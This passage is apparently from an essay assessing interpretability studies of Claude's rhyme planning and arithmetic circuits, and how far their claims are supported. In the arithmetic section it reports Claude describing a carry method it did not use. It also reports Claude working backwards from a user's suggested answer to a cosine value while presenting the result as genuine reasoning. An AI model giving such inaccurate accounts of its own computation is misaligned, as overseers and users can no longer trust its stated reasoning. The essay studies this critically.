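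Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more generous conclusion about 23 models, some with only a billion parameters. They took second lines that each model had written, removed the last word and the entire first line, and had the model supply the missing word. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the lines must have led up to it to some extent. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, whereas Hanna and Ameisen say that even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead. They disagree partly about how much preparation counts as planning. A line that slightly favours its rhyme is enough to pass the missing-word test, but Claude did much more than that with "rabbit" and "habit".

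Improvisation is also easy to mistake for planning. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first claimed to have replicated Claude's planning site in two small models, because steering worked at a single position. A July correction explained that this position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, where a network that improvises would also choose its word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) later tested the line break itself in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the steering didn't redirect the rhyme at the end. Replacing all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

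Jacopin thinks this limits where the finding applies but doesn't refute it, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much more capable network. That seems right. But these studies show that neither a readable rhyme at the line break nor steering that works at only one position is enough to establish planning. The case that Claude plans rests mainly on the changes in the middle of the line. Anthropic could strengthen it with Hanna and Ameisen's test, by cutting the last word off the lines Claude wrote under the "green" injection and checking whether "green" fits them better than it fits the original lines.

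People plan some of their words ahead when they speak, according to psychological studies that Maar and colleagues cite. Holyoak (2026), a psychologist who earlier suggested poetry as a test of whether AI can work like a human artist, writes that researchers have begun to identify some of the mechanisms behind language models' poems. Comparing those mechanisms with a poet's would require evidence about poets, such as their drafts and pauses. Unlike Claude here, a poet can go back and rewrite the start of a line to suit a better rhyme.

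On the weak reading, Claude planned "rabbit", but it is unknown how many of its other rhymes it plans. One seven-word line is not enough evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that models "may think on much longer horizons".

### 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude adds two-digit numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues then asked it to explain itself.

When Claude completes "calc: 36+59=", one group of features estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". Another group uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Both groups raise the score of "95". A rough estimate is enough because 95 is 3 away from 92, while the next closest number ending in 5, 85, is 7 away.

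The labels on these features are better supported than "Texas" or "rabbit". The researchers measured each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see when it was inactive as well as active. They also found the "6 + 9" feature active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement had started at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, so it would end at minute 45.

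The best test was a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The year should be 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", Claude wrote 1998. Suppressing "6 + 9" had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through later features, which is good evidence that the account is faithful.

The algorithm these features carry out is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues cite one group that describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", many separate patterns that each favour certain answers. The two-path account fits that description, but the features could also be parts of the helix method that other researchers have found.

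In the method that schools teach, 6 + 9 = 15 gives a 5 and a carried 1, which turns 3 + 5 = 8 into 9. In Claude's circuit, the rough estimate serves the same purpose as the carried 1, because it favours 95 over 85. Researchers could test whether Claude carried a 1 by replacing "6 + 9" with "1 + 2", which gives a 3 and nothing to carry. The answer should become 83 if Claude carried, and 93 if the two-path account is right, because 93 is the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92. The *Polymer* swap can't distinguish between these possibilities, because 9 + 9 also leaves a 1 to carry.

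When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum in this longer conversation too, and found the same features as before. So Claude's explanation correctly shows why the answer is 95, but not how Claude worked it out. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because Claude learned the two skills separately, learning to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and to add by whatever internal route produced the right numbers.

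In Searle's terms, Claude's explanation simulates what a person who had used the school method would say, but the model's circuit doesn't follow that method.

Anthropic describes Claude as seemingly "unaware" of its own strategy, which suggests more than the experiment showed. Researchers found that Claude's explanation of how it added was wrong, and "misdescribes" is enough to report that. On a weak reading, being aware of a method might mean that the explanation depends on the states that did the adding, so it would change if the method changed. Researchers could test this by altering the circuit and asking again.

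Claude's written steps sometimes describe its computation accurately. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it was. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't compute directly, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Its result changed when the suggested answer changed, whereas in the square-root problem it gave the correct result whatever the user suggested. The written reasoning can look equally convincing in both cases, so one has to change the hint or look inside the network to tell them apart.

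Like many people, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits. The rest of its method differs from written addition, but adults who add in their heads often don't use the written method either. To add 36 and 59, for instance, someone might add 60 to 36 and take away 1. People also give mistaken accounts of how they did something. Anyone scoring Claude on Lieto's grid would therefore first have to decide which human method to compare it with.

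### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples, which they describe as existence proofs, from these successes. This selection does limited harm to a claim about a single prompt, since the result of the swap from Texas to California holds even if other prompts aren't understood. It matters much more for a general claim like "Claude reasons in steps". Suppose researchers could read the graphs for 25 prompts out of 100 and found intermediate steps in all 25. The true share of prompts with intermediate steps could still be anywhere from 25% to 100%, and Claude may well do something messier on the prompts whose graphs they couldn't read.

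As precautions, the researchers tried to run the interventions only after choosing a case to study, and they settled the labels and groups before measuring the results. In the poetry study, they also got a result they hadn't expected. But they grouped the features by hand, and they call the diagrams subjective simplifications that capture only a small fraction of what Claude does.

The researchers give most weight to changes in Claude's output, which their method can't guarantee in advance. "Sacramento", "habit" and "1998" are all outputs. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. These three claims are falsifiable, since each output could have been different. Researchers outside Anthropic can't reproduce them, because they have neither Claude's weights nor the transcoder.

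| | Dallas | Rhyme | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | A "Texas" pattern determines which capital Claude names | A "rabbit" pattern at the line break shapes the line | Rough size and last digit combine to give 95 |
| Best evidence | Swapping in "California" gives "Sacramento" | Suppressing "rabbit" changes the middle of the line as well as the end | Swapping "6 + 9" for "9 + 9" turns 1995 into 1998 |
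| Main doubt | How strong the shortcut is | How often Claude does this | Which algorithm the features belong to |
| Labels | Good for the group, less so for single features | Good for "rabbit", too narrow as "planned word" | Very good |
| Likeness to people | Not tested | Not tested | Differs from written addition; not compared with mental arithmetic |
| Mental word, weak reading | "Reasons" is justified on this prompt | "Plans" is justified for this couplet | "Adds" is literally true; "carries the 1" has no support |
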